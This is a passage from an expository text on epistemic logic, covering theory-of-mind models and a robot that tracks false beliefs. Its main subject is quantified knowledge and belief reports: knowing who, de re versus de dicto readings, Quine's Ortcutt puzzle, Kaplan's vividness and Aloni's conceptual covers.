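| $u_2$ | drawer | no | to $u_2$ | to $u_2$ |

Mary's link goes from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and John's goes from $u_1$ to $u_2$, where the chocolate is in the drawer. Mary therefore believes that John believes it is in the drawer. She is wrong, because John's link at $u_0$ shows that he believes it is in the box. The same links answer the third-order question. John correctly believes that Mary believes that he believes it is in the drawer. Similarly, in the key story, if Bob had watched through a window as Ann opened the box, he would know that she knows where the key is, but she would not know that he knows.

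Bolander also proved that no ordinary event model with only two events can turn common belief about the drawer into this second-order mistake if everyone's beliefs stay consistent. It takes three events, and their links have the same pattern as the final model in the table, so whoever wrote that event model would have to solve the puzzle first. This is a good argument for the conditional links, although somebody still has to translate each sentence of the story into an action.

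Updates that delete worlds fail on some stories. Suppose Sally comes back and Anne truthfully tells her that the marble is in the box. The announcement's precondition, that the marble is in the box, is false at the only world Sally considers possible. The update deletes that world and leaves her with no links, which axiom D rules out. Lies, which appear in several classic false-belief stories, cause similar trouble. Logicians handle such cases with plausibility models, in which each agent ranks the worlds she cannot rule out. She believes whatever is true at the most plausible ones, and new evidence changes the ranking instead of deleting worlds. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) includes the related objection that dynamic epistemic logic starts from given states of knowledge and needs extra machinery once agents trust some sources more than others.

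### A robot that keeps track

Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, ran these models on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes, and two cameras beside the robot tracked their faces, their hands and the markers on the cubes. The software registered that a person had picked up a cube when their hand reached it, and that they had put it in a box when the cube then disappeared at the box's opening.

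After each action, the program makes two copies of the current model. It applies the change to one copy, for the people who saw the action, and leaves the other unchanged, for those who did not. A question such as "Where does A believe the red cube is?" becomes a formula with a variable, $B_A\mathit{In}(\mathit{red},x)$, and the program looks for the boxes that make it true.

Fifty people who did not know the robot acted out the Sally-Anne story in 25 pairs. The robot identified the false belief correctly all 25 times, but in most runs someone had to repeat an action that the cameras had missed, usually because a cube moved too fast for a sharp image. The logic guarantees the right answer if it is given the right actions, so the experiment mainly tested the robot's vision.

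Dissing and Bolander then designed a new story on paper and acted it out in front of the robot, without programming anything for it. A, B and C can all see a cube in box 1. A leaves. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back to box 1. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves. A and B now both believe that the cube is in box 2, which is true, though B is right only by luck. Each also believes that the other believes it is in box 1. The robot correctly answered where A believes the cube is and where A believes B thinks it is.

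The robot can also use its model to decide when to speak. If someone says they have come for a cube, it tells them where the cube is only if they don't already have the right belief. If someone reaches for a box that they wrongly believe contains a cube, it tells them where the cube has gone.

For simplicity, the program assumes that everyone in the room sees everyone else and notices who comes and goes, which excludes the case of John at the window. It also assumes that the robot's own beliefs about the table are always correct, so the robot can represent any number of mistaken people but cannot discover its own mistakes.

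The product update gives the correct beliefs after every step of a story, so it can also be used to check a language model's reasoning. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 short stories and had a language model reason through them step by step. A program based on event models labelled each step right or wrong, and they trained a second model on those labels to score reasoning. Small language models then wrote up to 1,024 attempts at each new story, and the scores decided which answer to keep. The average accuracy of one of them, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, rose from 47.4% to 81.0%. The test stories came from the same kind of generator as the training stories, so some of the gain may not carry over to stories that people write.

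## Quantifiers and knowledge: knowing that there is one, and knowing which one

With two boxes, $K_a p\vee K_a\neg p$ is enough to express "Ann knows which box holds the key". Three boxes need a different formula, $K_a p_1\vee K_a p_2\vee K_a p_3$, with one letter per box. The formula therefore depends on the number of boxes, though an English speaker can use the sentence without knowing that number. No formula of this kind can express "Ann knows what number Bob is thinking of", because there are infinitely many possible answers and, as Wang points out, a list of alternatives joined by "or" cannot cover them.

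Quantifiers give one formula that works for any number of boxes. There are two places to put "some":

- $K_a\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge \mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$: Ann knows that some box holds the key.
- $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$: there is a box that Ann knows holds the key, or in other words, she knows which box.

In the two-box model, Ann has looked and Bob hasn't. Both formulas are true of Ann at $w_1$, because $w_1$ is the only world she cannot rule out and the key is in box 1 there. Bob can rule out neither $w_1$ nor $w_2$. The key is in some box at both worlds, so $K_b\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge \mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ is true. But $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_b\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ is false, because box 1 is empty at $w_2$ and box 2 is empty at $w_1$.

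Since $K$ works like "every" over worlds, this is the difference between "every … some" and "some … every". If the quantifier is inside the scope of $K$, a different box can make the formula true at each world, but if it is outside, the same box must make it true at all of them. Knowing which box implies knowing that there is one, provided that the boxes are boxes in every world, but knowing that there is one doesn't imply knowing which.

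Philosophers call a report de dicto (about what is said) when the quantifier is inside the knowledge or belief operator, and de re (about the thing) when it is outside. English sentences are often ambiguous between the two. "Bob thinks someone has looked" could mean that he suspects a particular person, or that he thinks someone looked but has no one in mind, perhaps because he noticed an open lid.

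### Three places for "some" in a nested report

In a report with two attitude operators, the quantifier can go in three places. The table gives the truth values at $1L$, where the key is in box 1 and Ann has looked.

| Formula | English | Bob watched her look | Bob unsure whether she looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_bK_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ | There is a box that Bob knows Ann knows holds the key | false | false |
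| $K_b\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ | Bob knows that Ann knows which box holds the key | true | true only if she looked at every world he leaves open, so false |
| $K_bK_a\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge \mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ | Bob knows that Ann knows that some box holds the key | true | true |

When Bob watched, he cannot rule out either $1L$ or $2L$, but Ann can tell them apart. With $\exists x$ in front of both operators, one has to pick a box before following any links. Box 1 fails because Bob's link to $2L$, followed by Ann's link from $2L$ to itself, leads to a world where the key is in box 2. Box 2 fails in the same way at $1L$. With $\exists x$ between the operators, one follows Bob's link before picking a box, so box 1 works at $1L$ and box 2 works at $2L$. With $\exists x$ after both operators, one picks a box at the end of the path, and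 every world has a box with the key in it.

When Bob is unsure whether Ann looked, the middle formula is false because he leaves open $1N$ and $2N$, where she hasn't.

For the top formula to be true, Bob would have to see which box Ann found the key in. Since knowledge transmits, he would then also know where the key is. Belief doesn't transmit, so $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge B_bB_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ can be true even if Bob thinks the key is somewhere else. The Sally-Anne task requires this kind of belief, because the child has to name the place where Sally thinks the marble is, not just believe that she has some view about it.

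Quantifiers can also range over the people who know. "Bob knows that someone knows where the key is" needs a variable as the subscript of $K$, as in $K_b\exists y\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_y\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$. In the language used so far, subscripts are fixed labels, so agents cannot be unsure who somebody is. Term-modal logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Fitting, Thalmann and Voronkov (2001), allows variables and names as subscripts.

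In *An Egocentric Logic of De Dicto and De Re Knowing Who*, Epstein, Naumov and Tao give an example from the party game Mafia. One of three players is secretly the mafia and has just silently chosen a victim while the others had their eyes shut. An innocent player knows that the mafia knows who the victim is, but he doesn't know of any particular player that they know it, because either of the other two could be the mafia. He is uncertain about who the knower is as well as what the knower knows.

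### Knowing who somebody is

So far each name has picked out the same object at every world, but a description such as "the box that holds the key" can pick out different objects at different worlds. Let $h$ stand for this description, so that $h$ is box 1 at $w_1$ and box 2 at $w_2$. "Bob knows which box $h$ is" then becomes $\exists xK_b(h=x)$, which is false. Moving $K_b$ in front of the quantifier gives $K_b\exists x(h=x)$, "Bob knows that $h$ is something or other", which is true but gives almost no information about Bob.

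Hintikka proposed this analysis for "knows who" in 1962 and contrasted the two orders in the same way. On his account, someone knows who Mary is when they have a particular person in mind and know that this person is Mary.

Hintikka (1989), in *Questioning as a Philosophical Method*, used the analysis to explain what counts as an answer to a question. Someone who asks "Who killed Roger Ackroyd?" (the victim in an Agatha Christie novel) wants to be able to say truthfully "I know who killed Roger Ackroyd". In the formula, $K$ is the questioner's knowledge:

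$$\exists xK\,\mathit{Killed}(x,\mathit{ackroyd})$$

Suppose somebody truthfully replies "$d$", where $d$ may be a name or a description. The questioner now knows that $d$ killed Ackroyd, $K\,\mathit{Killed}(d,\mathit{ackroyd})$. In every world she cannot rule out, whoever $d$ is there did it, but $d$ may be a different person in different worlds. She knows who did it only if $d$ is the same person in all of them:

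$$\exists xK(d=x)$$

This is Hintikka's conclusiveness condition, which requires the questioner to know who $d$ is. If it holds, the same person is $d$ at every world she leaves open, and therefore killed Ackroyd at all of them. If Ackroyd could have had only one killer, the condition is also necessary for her to know who killed him.

Wang gives "the first speaker" as a reply to "Who gave the first speech?" that fails the condition. Suppose Carol arrived late and cannot rule out a world where Ann spoke first or a world where Bob did. With $f$ for "the first speaker", $K_c\mathit{SpokeFirst}(f)$ is true, because $f$ is Ann in the first world and Bob in the second, and each spoke first in that world. But $\exists xK_c\mathit{SpokeFirst}(x)$ is false, since neither Ann nor Bob spoke first in both worlds. Replacing $f$ with "someone" outside the operator therefore turns a trivial truth into a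 false claim about what Carol knows.

In ordinary first-order logic the step is harmless: if $f$ spoke first, then someone did. Inside $K$ it needs an extra premise, which Aloni, in *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic*, writes in the following form, here with a subscript for the agent:

$$\exists xK_a(x=t)\rightarrow(K_a\varphi(t)\rightarrow\exists xK_a\varphi(x))$$

The premise isn't enough if $\varphi$ contains another agent's operator. Suppose Bob has looked and knows that Ann hasn't. Bob knows which box $h$ is. He also knows that Ann knows the key is in $h$, since $h$ is by definition the box with the key in it. But he doesn't know, of any particular box, that Ann knows the key is in it. The premise makes $h$ the same box in every world compatible with what Bob knows, but Ann's links lead from there to worlds where $h$ is the other box.

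Under the conclusiveness condition, I can accept "$d$" as an answer only when I know who $d$ is. This seems to imply that I must have had the answer already, a problem Hintikka connects with the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can inquire into what they don't know. He replies that I need to know who $d$ is only after I get the answer. A good answer names the killer and also supplies whatever else the questioner needs to know who that is.

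Wang notes that it is debatable whether everyday questions demand this much. A detective who learns that the killer is the tenant of flat 4 has learned something useful, even if she couldn't pick him out in the street. Hintikka himself wrote in 1962 that the criteria for knowing who someone is are "highly variable". In an example from Aloni, two cards lie face down, the Ace of Hearts and the Ace of Spades. You know that the Ace of Hearts wins, but not which of the two it is. "You know which card is the winning card" seems true if someone is asking about the rules and false if they want to bet.

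The same thing happens with people. At a party I may know who Bill is in the sense that I can point at him, or in the sense that I know he is the mayor. In *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka took these to be two kinds of quantifier and matched them with two systems in the brain, one for identifying what we see and one for locating it. Epstein and colleagues describe a blind date on which two women learn that one of the two men has a birthday. One woman works out his name but not which man has that name, and the other works out which man it is but not his name. They call the first woman's knowledge de dicto, a narrower use of the term than the one above, since she knows the man's name and not only that somebody has a birthday.

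So whether $\exists xK(d=x)$ is true depends on what counts as the same object from world to world. For Aloni, the context determines this by supplying the set of ways of identifying objects (a "conceptual cover") that the quantifier ranges over. In the key story, the boxes are in plain view and the only question is which one to open, so the problem doesn't arise.

### One answer, or all of them

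A key can be in only one box, but several people may have looked. "Bob knows who has looked" then has at least three readings:

| Formula | What Bob has to know |
|---|---|
| $\exists xK_b\mathit{Looked}(x)$ | of at least one person, that they have looked |
| $\forall x(\mathit{Looked}(x)\rightarrow K_b\mathit{Looked}(x))$ | of everyone who has looked, that they have |
| $\forall x(K_b\mathit{Looked}(x)\vee K_b\neg\mathit{Looked}(x))$ | of each person, whether they have looked |

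Suppose Ann and Carol have looked and Dan hasn't. If Bob saw only Ann look, he meets only the top condition. If he saw both women look but doesn't know whether Dan did, he meets the middle one too. He meets the bottom one if he also knows that Dan hasn't looked.

Linguists call the top reading "mention-some" and distinguish it from "mention-all" readings, which require knowing every answer. Hintikka raised the middle reading for the case of several killers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the bottom formula for "Bob knows who came to the party". Which reading is right seems to depend on the purpose. Knowing one shop is enough to know where to get a spare key cut, but a dinner host needs to know about everyone to know who is coming.

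False beliefs complicate the mention-some reading. If someone has one correct proof of a theorem and wrongly believes that another one also works, the formula with $\exists x$ is true of her. Whether she knows how to prove the theorem is less clear, and logicians have only started to study such cases.

### A different person for every mother

Hintikka's example "I know whom every young mother should trust", with the intended answer "her own mother", doesn't fit any of these patterns. Let $M(x)$ mean that $x$ is a young mother and $T(x,y)$ that $x$ should trust $y$. The formula $\exists yK\forall x(M(x)\rightarrow T(x,y))$ requires there to be one person whom I know every young mother should trust. The formula $K\forall x(M(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,T(x,y))$ only requires me to know that each young mother should trust somebody.

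The intended answer pairs each mother with a person of her own. Hintikka therefore puts a function in front, which gives one object for each object:

$$\exists fK\forall x(M(x)\rightarrow T(x,f(x)))$$

The quantifier $\exists f$ ranges over functions, whereas first-order quantifiers range over objects. A conclusiveness condition again requires the speaker to know which function $f$ is. Otherwise, "whomever she should trust" would count as an answer.

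Hintikka thought this form of knowledge was found throughout science. An experimenter who wants to know how one variable depends on another gets a curve on graph paper, but she has a full answer only when she knows which function the curve represents. He concluded that even purely experimental science needs mathematics, since knowing which function it is is mathematical knowledge.

He was uneasy about quantifying over functions and later avoided it by using a slash to mark a quantifier as independent of an operator before it. For example, $K(\exists x/K)\varphi(x)$ means the same as $\exists xK\varphi(x)$. The mother example becomes $K\forall x(\exists y/K)(M(x)\rightarrow T(x,y))$, where the choice of $y$ may depend on $x$ but not on the world.

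### Knowing whether, and why nobody "believes whether"

"Ann knows whether $p$" is the simplest report with an embedded question, and its formula, $K_a p\vee K_a\neg p$, needs no quantifier. Knowing whether $p$ is the same as knowing whether $\neg p$, but this equivalence fails for "knows that".

Knowing whether does not obey the counterpart of axiom K either. Ann may know whether "if the key is in box 1, then Bob is lying" is true, and whether the key is in box 1, without knowing whether Bob is lying. This happens when she knows that the key is not in box 1, because the conditional is then true whether or not Bob is lying, at least on the usual reading of "if … then" in logic.

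Wang describes a trick that does work for a student who wants to know whether he passed an exam but doesn't like to ask. He instead asks the teacher, "Did Jane or I pass?" and "Is it true that if Jane passed, I did too?" He passed if both answers are yes, and failed if either is no.

"Knowing whether" also gives a more optimistic version of Fitch's paradox. Ann can never know the Moore sentence "the key is in box 1 and Ann doesn't know it", but once Bob announces it, she knows whether it is true, because she knows it is now false. In this sense every proposition is eventually knowable, though its truth value may change in the process.

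English speakers can say "Ann knows where the key is", "Ann forgot where the key is" and "Ann remembers whether she looked", but not "Ann believes where the key is". Wang calls this a striking fact that holds across languages. It is awkward for philosophers who think of knowledge as belief plus something more, because if knowing is a kind of believing, one would expect the two verbs to take the same clauses.

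The grammar of the formulas does not explain the difference, because the formulas for belief are also well formed. The formula $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge B_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$ means that there is a box Ann believes the key is in, and $B_a p\vee B_a\neg p$ means that she has an opinion about $p$. Linguists have offered factivity as one explanation. If Ann knows of some box that the key is in it, then the key is in it, so she has the answer to "where is the key?". If she only believes it of some box, she may have the wrong box. But there are exceptions, so factivity is probably not the full explanation.

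### When the worlds contain different objects

All the models so far have the same objects at every world. People can be unsure what exists, though. Suppose Ann has seen that boxes 1 and 2 are empty, and she doesn't know whether there is a third box in the cupboard. Let the quantifiers range over boxes only:

| World | Boxes that exist there | Key |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (actual) | 1, 2 | in Bob's pocket |
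| $u_2$ | 1, 2, 3 | in box 3 |

At $u_1$, $\forall xK_a\mathit{Empty}(x)$ is true, because both boxes that exist there are empty at both worlds. $K_a\forall x\,\mathit{Empty}(x)$ is false, because box 3 is not empty at $u_2$. So Ann knows of each box that it is empty, but she does not know that every box is empty.

The principle that the first formula implies the second is called the Barcan formula, after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus. It holds when every world has the same objects. Whether to accept it therefore depends on whether an agent can consider it possible that there are objects that don't actually exist.

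Objects that are missing from a world cause a different difficulty. Suppose instead that a third box does exist and is empty, but Ann still cannot rule out $u_1$, where there is no box 3. If "the key is in box 3" counts as false at $u_1$, then "the key is not in box 3" is true at both worlds, and Ann counts as knowing of box 3 that the key isn't in it. This is a strange result, because she isn't sure that box 3 exists.

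Epstein and colleagues avoid this when the objects are people. In their models an agent can be absent from some worlds, and knowing de re who someone is requires that the person be present in every world the knower considers possible. They also require every name to refer to someone at every world where its user is present. Without this condition, a woman on the blind date could count as knowing who has the birthday, namely Santa Claus, because no Santa Claus would exist to make the claim false.

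### Knowing what and knowing how as operators of their own

Wang proposes leaving quantifiers out of the language and giving each kind of knowing its own operator. For "knows what", he uses an operator that Jan Plaza introduced in 1989. The formula $\mathit{Kv}_a h$, read "Ann knows what $h$ is", is true at a world if $h$ is the same object at all the worlds Ann cannot rule out there. When all worlds have the same objects, the formula is equivalent to $\exists xK_a(h=x)$.

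The operator $\mathit{Kv}$ can be nested like any other. When Bob has watched Ann look, he knows that she knows which box it is but doesn't know himself, so $K_b\mathit{Kv}_a h\wedge\neg\mathit{Kv}_b h$ is true. Replacing $\mathit{Kv}$ with $K$ and $h$ with a sentence $p$ gives $K_bK_a p\wedge\neg K_b p$, which is a contradiction because if Bob knows that Ann knows $p$, he knows $p$ too.

A public announcement deletes the worlds where a sentence is false. The matching event for values is a public inspection of $h$, which deletes the worlds where $h$ differs from its actual value. Public inspection lets us write that Ann knows one thing depends on another. For example, if Ann knows that the number on the key's tag determines which box the key belongs in, then she knows that she would know the box after a public inspection of the tag.

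"Knows how" needs more than a new condition on names. Suppose Ann hasn't looked and is allowed to open only one box. Opening box 1 gets her the key at $1N$, and opening box 2 gets her the key at $2N$. She knows that some action will get her the key, but there is no action that she knows will work. If she is allowed to open both, "open box 1, then box 2" works at both worlds, so she knows how to get the key.

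Wang's operator $\mathit{Kh}(\psi,\varphi)$, "the agent knows how to achieve $\varphi$ given $\psi$", follows this pattern. It is true if a single fixed sequence of actions leads to $\varphi$ from every world where $\psi$ is true, without ever getting stuck on the way. The condition $\psi$ is included because people can know how to do things they can't do at the moment. For example, a pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play.

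Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Those who think it is hold, roughly, that someone knows how to do a thing when there is some way of doing it that she knows to be a way of doing it, so "some" again comes before $K$. The know-how operator lets logicians study principles about knowing how without first settling this disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the principle that whoever knows how to achieve something knows how to achieve it knowingly. This fails for someone who knows how to get drunk but won't notice when she is.

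These operators provide a small language whose axioms are directly about the kind of knowledge in question. For many of these logics, a program can always determine whether a formula is valid, which is not true of first-order epistemic logic in general. But the parts of a report can no longer be used separately. For example, Wang points out that the language can't build up "John knows what Mary knows about logic" from its parts. The operators also don't solve the two-card problem, because each one has a fixed meaning that can't vary with context.

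For nested reports, the loss depends on the verb. With knowledge, a "some" that stands before both operators is still expressible. "There is a box that Bob knows Ann knows is $h$" is equivalent to $\mathit{Kv}_b h\wedge K_b\mathit{Kv}_a h$, because if Ann knows that $h$ is a certain box, then it is that box. The corresponding equivalence fails for belief. Bob may believe that Ann has a definite view about where the key is, with or without having a definite belief about what her view is. A belief version of $\mathit{Kv}$ can express that Bob thinks Ann has a view about the key's location and that he has one himself, but not that her view is the same in every world compatible with his beliefs. Distinguishing the two cases requires a quantifier, unless the language has a separate sentence for each box.

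## Names and identity inside other people's beliefs

The boxes in the key story stand side by side in plain view, so nobody takes one for another. People more easily mistake the identity of a star or a person. The evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus, but Ann may not know this, so she can believe that the evening star will be out tonight without believing that the morning star will.

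Outside belief reports, a speaker can always swap one name of a thing for another. If the evening star is the morning star and the evening star is bright, then the morning star is bright. With $t$ and $t'$ for names:

$$t=t'\rightarrow(\varphi(t)\rightarrow\varphi(t'))$$

Substitution of identicals fails when the name is within the scope of $B$ or $K$. Let $e$ stand for "the evening star" and $m$ for "the morning star". Both names refer to Venus at the actual world. The only world compatible with Ann's beliefs is $v$, where $e$ refers to Venus, which is out tonight, and $m$ refers to another planet, which isn't. Then $e=m$ and $B_a\mathit{Out}(e)$ are true at the actual world, but $B_a\mathit{Out}(m)$ is false.

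Kripke models can represent Ann's mistake because a name can pick out different objects at different worlds. In the standard semantics, though, a variable keeps the same object as its value from world to world, so $B_a\mathit{Out}(x)$ is true in this model when $x$ is Venus. An equally good model would make the morning star Venus at $v$ and the evening star the other planet. The reports with $e$ and $m$ would keep their truth values, but $B_a\mathit{Out}(x)$ would be false of Venus. Ann's state of mind is the same in both models, so whether she believes of Venus itself that it is out seems to depend on an arbitrary choice between them.

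### Ralph and Ortcutt

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a difficulty of this kind in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), before Kripke models existed. He began with the de re and de dicto readings of "Ralph believes that someone is a spy":

- $\exists xB_r\mathit{Spy}(x)$: there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.
- $B_r\exists x\,\mathit{Spy}(x)$: Ralph believes that there are spies.

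Most people believe that there are spies without suspecting anyone in particular. Other verbs, such as "want", also have both this general use and a specific one. Someone who wants a sloop may want a certain boat or only relief from "slooplessness". Spanish marks the difference with the mood of the verb. Someone looking for "un perro que habla" has a particular talking dog in mind, while someone looking for "un perro que hable" wants any dog that talks.

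Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat several times in suspicious circumstances, and he thinks the man is a spy. He also vaguely knows of a grey-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He believes this man is not a spy. Ralph does not realise that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt.

Ortcutt is the only candidate, so there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy only if $B_r\mathit{Spy}(x)$ is true when $x$ is Ortcutt. If Ralph's belief about the man in the brown hat is enough to make it true, then Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy. But Ralph will also say that Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy, so he would be sincerely denying a sentence that he believes.

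The alternative is to let the truth of a belief report depend on which description of a person it uses, which Quine calls referential opacity. This is required if Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man seen at the beach is one, because both men are Ortcutt. But then neither report describes a relation between Ralph and Ortcutt. The variable $x$ stands for the man without describing him, so nothing determines whether $B_r\mathit{Spy}(x)$ is true. Quine therefore ruled $\exists xB_r\mathit{Spy}(x)$ to be nonsense.

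He did not want to give up the English sentence, though, since there is plainly a difference between Ralph and someone who merely believes that spies exist. His solution was a second belief relation with three places, one each for a believer, an object and a property: Ralph believes spyhood *of* Ortcutt. The name in the object's place behaves normally. Any other name of the man can replace it, and a quantifier can bind it. Quine also allowed the step from "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" to "Ralph believes spyhood of the man in the brown hat", which he called exportation. His verdicts on the story are these:

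| Report | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ralph believes that there are spies | true |
| Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy | true |
| Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is a spy | false |
| Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy | false |
| Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt | true |
| Ralph believes non-spyhood of Ortcutt | true |
| There is someone of whom Ralph believes spyhood | true |

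On Quine's account, Ralph does not contradict himself, because his two beliefs about Ortcutt do not combine into Ralph believing of Ortcutt that he is both a spy and not a spy.

Quine distrusted properties because he thought nobody had a clear account of when two of them are the same. Sets have such an account, but they can't replace properties here. The set of unicorns and the set of griffins are both empty and therefore the same set, yet a person can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. He suggested using sentences with a gap instead, so that Ralph believes "… is a spy" to be true of Ortcutt. He accepted the odd consequence that a mouse's fear of a cat becomes a relation between the mouse and an English sentence.

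### Kaplan and the shortest spy

The three-place relation is a new primitive, and Quine does not explain what has to hold between Ralph and Ortcutt for it to be true. Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, defined it from ordinary belief in sentences, together with names. A name here is any expression for a single thing, including a description. His initial version of "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" was:

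$$\exists\alpha\,(\alpha\text{ denotes Ortcutt}\;\wedge\;\text{Ralph believes “}\alpha\text{ is a spy”})$$

"The man in the brown hat" is such an $\alpha$, so the report is true. "The man seen at the beach" also makes "Ralph believes Ortcutt not to be a spy" true. For Ralph to believe Ortcutt to be both a spy and not a spy, a single name would have to occur in both beliefs, and none does. The definition therefore gives Quine's verdicts and also justifies exportation.

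It also justifies exportation in cases where exportation should fail. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height. He then believes the sentence "the shortest spy is a spy". If there is one shortest spy, "the shortest spy" denotes that person, and exportation lets us conclude that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. But Ralph has no suspect, and the FBI would have no reason to interview him.

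Kaplan concluded that denoting isn't enough. A name $\alpha$ *represents* a person $x$ to Ralph only if:

- $\alpha$ denotes $x$;
- $\alpha$ is a name *of* $x$ for Ralph, meaning that $x$ played a suitable part in how Ralph came to have the name;
- $\alpha$ is vivid, meaning that it brings together enough of what Ralph believes to give $x$ a substantial role in his picture of the world.

He explained "of" by comparison with photographs. A photograph of one twin resembles the other equally well, but it is only of the twin who stood in front of the camera. A bad photograph of somebody is still of them, even if it looks more like a stranger. "The shortest spy" fits the shortest spy as a photograph might fit a stranger, since that man had nothing to do with Ralph's coming to use the phrase. So the name is not of him, and the unwanted step fails.

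The vividness requirement handles another case. When Holmes first examines a victim, "the murderer" denotes the murderer, and it is a name of him because his crime led Holmes to use it. Yet it would be wrong to report that there is someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer, since that would suggest an arrest was near. The report becomes true later in the investigation, when Holmes has enough evidence about the man.

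In the key story, Bob believes "the box that holds the key holds the key". The description denotes box 1, but nothing about box 1 in particular led him to this belief, so he does not believe of box 1 that it holds the key. Hintikka's formula gives the same answer, but the reason is that the description picks out different boxes at different worlds.

The definition is probably as precise as the everyday notion allows. Kaplan acknowledged that vividness comes in degrees and depends partly on one's interests. He also accepted that two vivid names can represent the same person to someone who thinks they name two people. If both of Ralph's names for Ortcutt are vivid, Ralph still believes Ortcutt to be a spy and also believes him not to be one.

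This happens because Kaplan requires only one suitable name. In the models of Corsi and Orlandelli's *Free Quantified Epistemic Logics* (2013), an object can have several representatives in the worlds compatible with an agent's information, and the agent knows something of the object only if it is true of every representative in every such world. Ralph's worlds contain two representatives of Ortcutt, one a spy and one not, so on this account he neither believes Ortcutt to be a spy nor believes him not to be one. This removes the conflict, but it also means that Ralph suspects nobody, which is hard to accept, since he has been watching the man in the brown hat for weeks.

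### The same formula under two covers

Aloni lets the context decide which way of identifying people counts. Her conceptual covers, which explained the two readings of "You know which card is the winning card", have an exact definition. A concept is a function that gives one object for each world, as "the man in the brown hat" does. A conceptual cover $CC$ is a set of concepts such that, at every world $w$, every object $d$ is the value of exactly one concept in the set:

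$$\forall w\;\forall d\;\exists!\,c\in CC:\;c(w)=d$$

For two cards lying face down, {the card on the left, the card on the right} is a cover, and so is {the Ace of Spades, the Ace of Hearts}. But {the card on the left, the Ace of Spades} is not a cover, because at a world where the left-hand card is the Ace of Spades, both descriptions pick out that card and neither picks out the other.

Each variable now has an index $n$, and the context assigns a cover to each index. The formula $\exists x_n\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true for at least one concept in the cover assigned to $n$, where $x_n$ stands for that concept's value at each world.

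The Ortcutt story needs only two men, Ortcutt and a neighbour called Lee. Suppose Ralph's beliefs leave open a single world $v$. There the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach are different people, and only the man in the hat is a spy. Here are two covers:

| Cover | Concept | Value at the actual world | Value at $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| hat | the man in the brown hat | Ortcutt | the spy |
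| hat | the other man | Lee | the man who is not a spy |
| beach | the man seen at the beach | Ortcutt | the man who is not a spy |
| beach | the other man | Lee | the spy |

"Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" becomes:

$$\exists x_n(x_n=\mathit{ortcutt}\wedge B_r\mathit{Spy}(x_n))$$

Under the hat cover, the only concept whose value at the actual world is Ortcutt is "the man in the brown hat". Its value at $v$ is a spy, so the formula is true. Under the beach cover, that concept is "the man seen at the beach", whose value at $v$ is not a spy, so the formula is false. If $\neg\mathit{Spy}$ replaces $\mathit{Spy}$, the formula is false under the hat cover and true under the beach cover.

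This also deals with the arbitrary choice in the Venus example. The table doesn't specify which of the two men at $v$ is "really" Ortcutt, and it doesn't need to, because the concepts connect the worlds and the labels on the objects have no effect.

Aloni therefore answers "It depends" to Quine's question of whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy. Both "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" and "Ralph believes Ortcutt not to be a spy" can be true, but only if the cover changes between them. No single cover makes Ralph inconsistent, because the hat concept and the beach concept both pick out Ortcutt in the actual world and so can't belong to the same cover. She thinks the story remains puzzling however often one reads it because it makes both covers equally prominent, and the reader has to pick one for each sentence.

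Requiring a cover to include everybody has an awkward side effect in such a small model. The formula $\exists x_nB_r\mathit{Spy}(x_n)$, which doesn't mention Ortcutt, is true even under the beach cover because of the concept whose actual value is Lee, whom Ralph has never suspected. The problem can disappear in a model with more men and several worlds compatible with Ralph's beliefs, since the cover may then contain no concept that picks out a spy in all of those worlds.

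A cover that contains "the shortest spy" would make the report about Ralph and the FBI true again. Aloni rules it out on conversational grounds, because a speaker who had that cover in mind would be giving almost no information. This moves the vagueness that Kaplan located in vividness to the choice of cover, which keeps the logic simple. When the cover stays fixed throughout a context, the valid formulas are exactly those of ordinary quantified epistemic logic.

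Using two covers at once is useful even when no one is mistaken about an identity. An example is the linguist Irene Heim's sentence "John knows the capital that Fred knows". On one reading, there is a country whose capital both men can name. On the other, John knows which country's capital Fred can name, though John may not be able to name it himself. The second reading is a nested attribution with a different cover for each man. The variable for $K_{\mathit{john}}$ ranges over "the capital of Italy", "the capital of Germany" and so on, and the variable for $K_{\mathit{fred}}$ ranges over "Rome", "Berlin" and so on.

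### A witch who does not exist

Ortcutt at least exists. In 1967 the British philosopher Peter Geach published an example in which there may be nobody for the beliefs to be about:

*Hob thinks a witch has blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether she killed Cob's sow.*

(This Bob is a farmer, not the Bob in the key example.) Suppose there are no witches, and Hob and Nob don't suspect any real woman, but both have heard a rumour that a witch is about. The sentence still seems true on a natural reading, in which "she" is the witch Hob has in mind. Geach called the relation between the two thoughts intentional identity.

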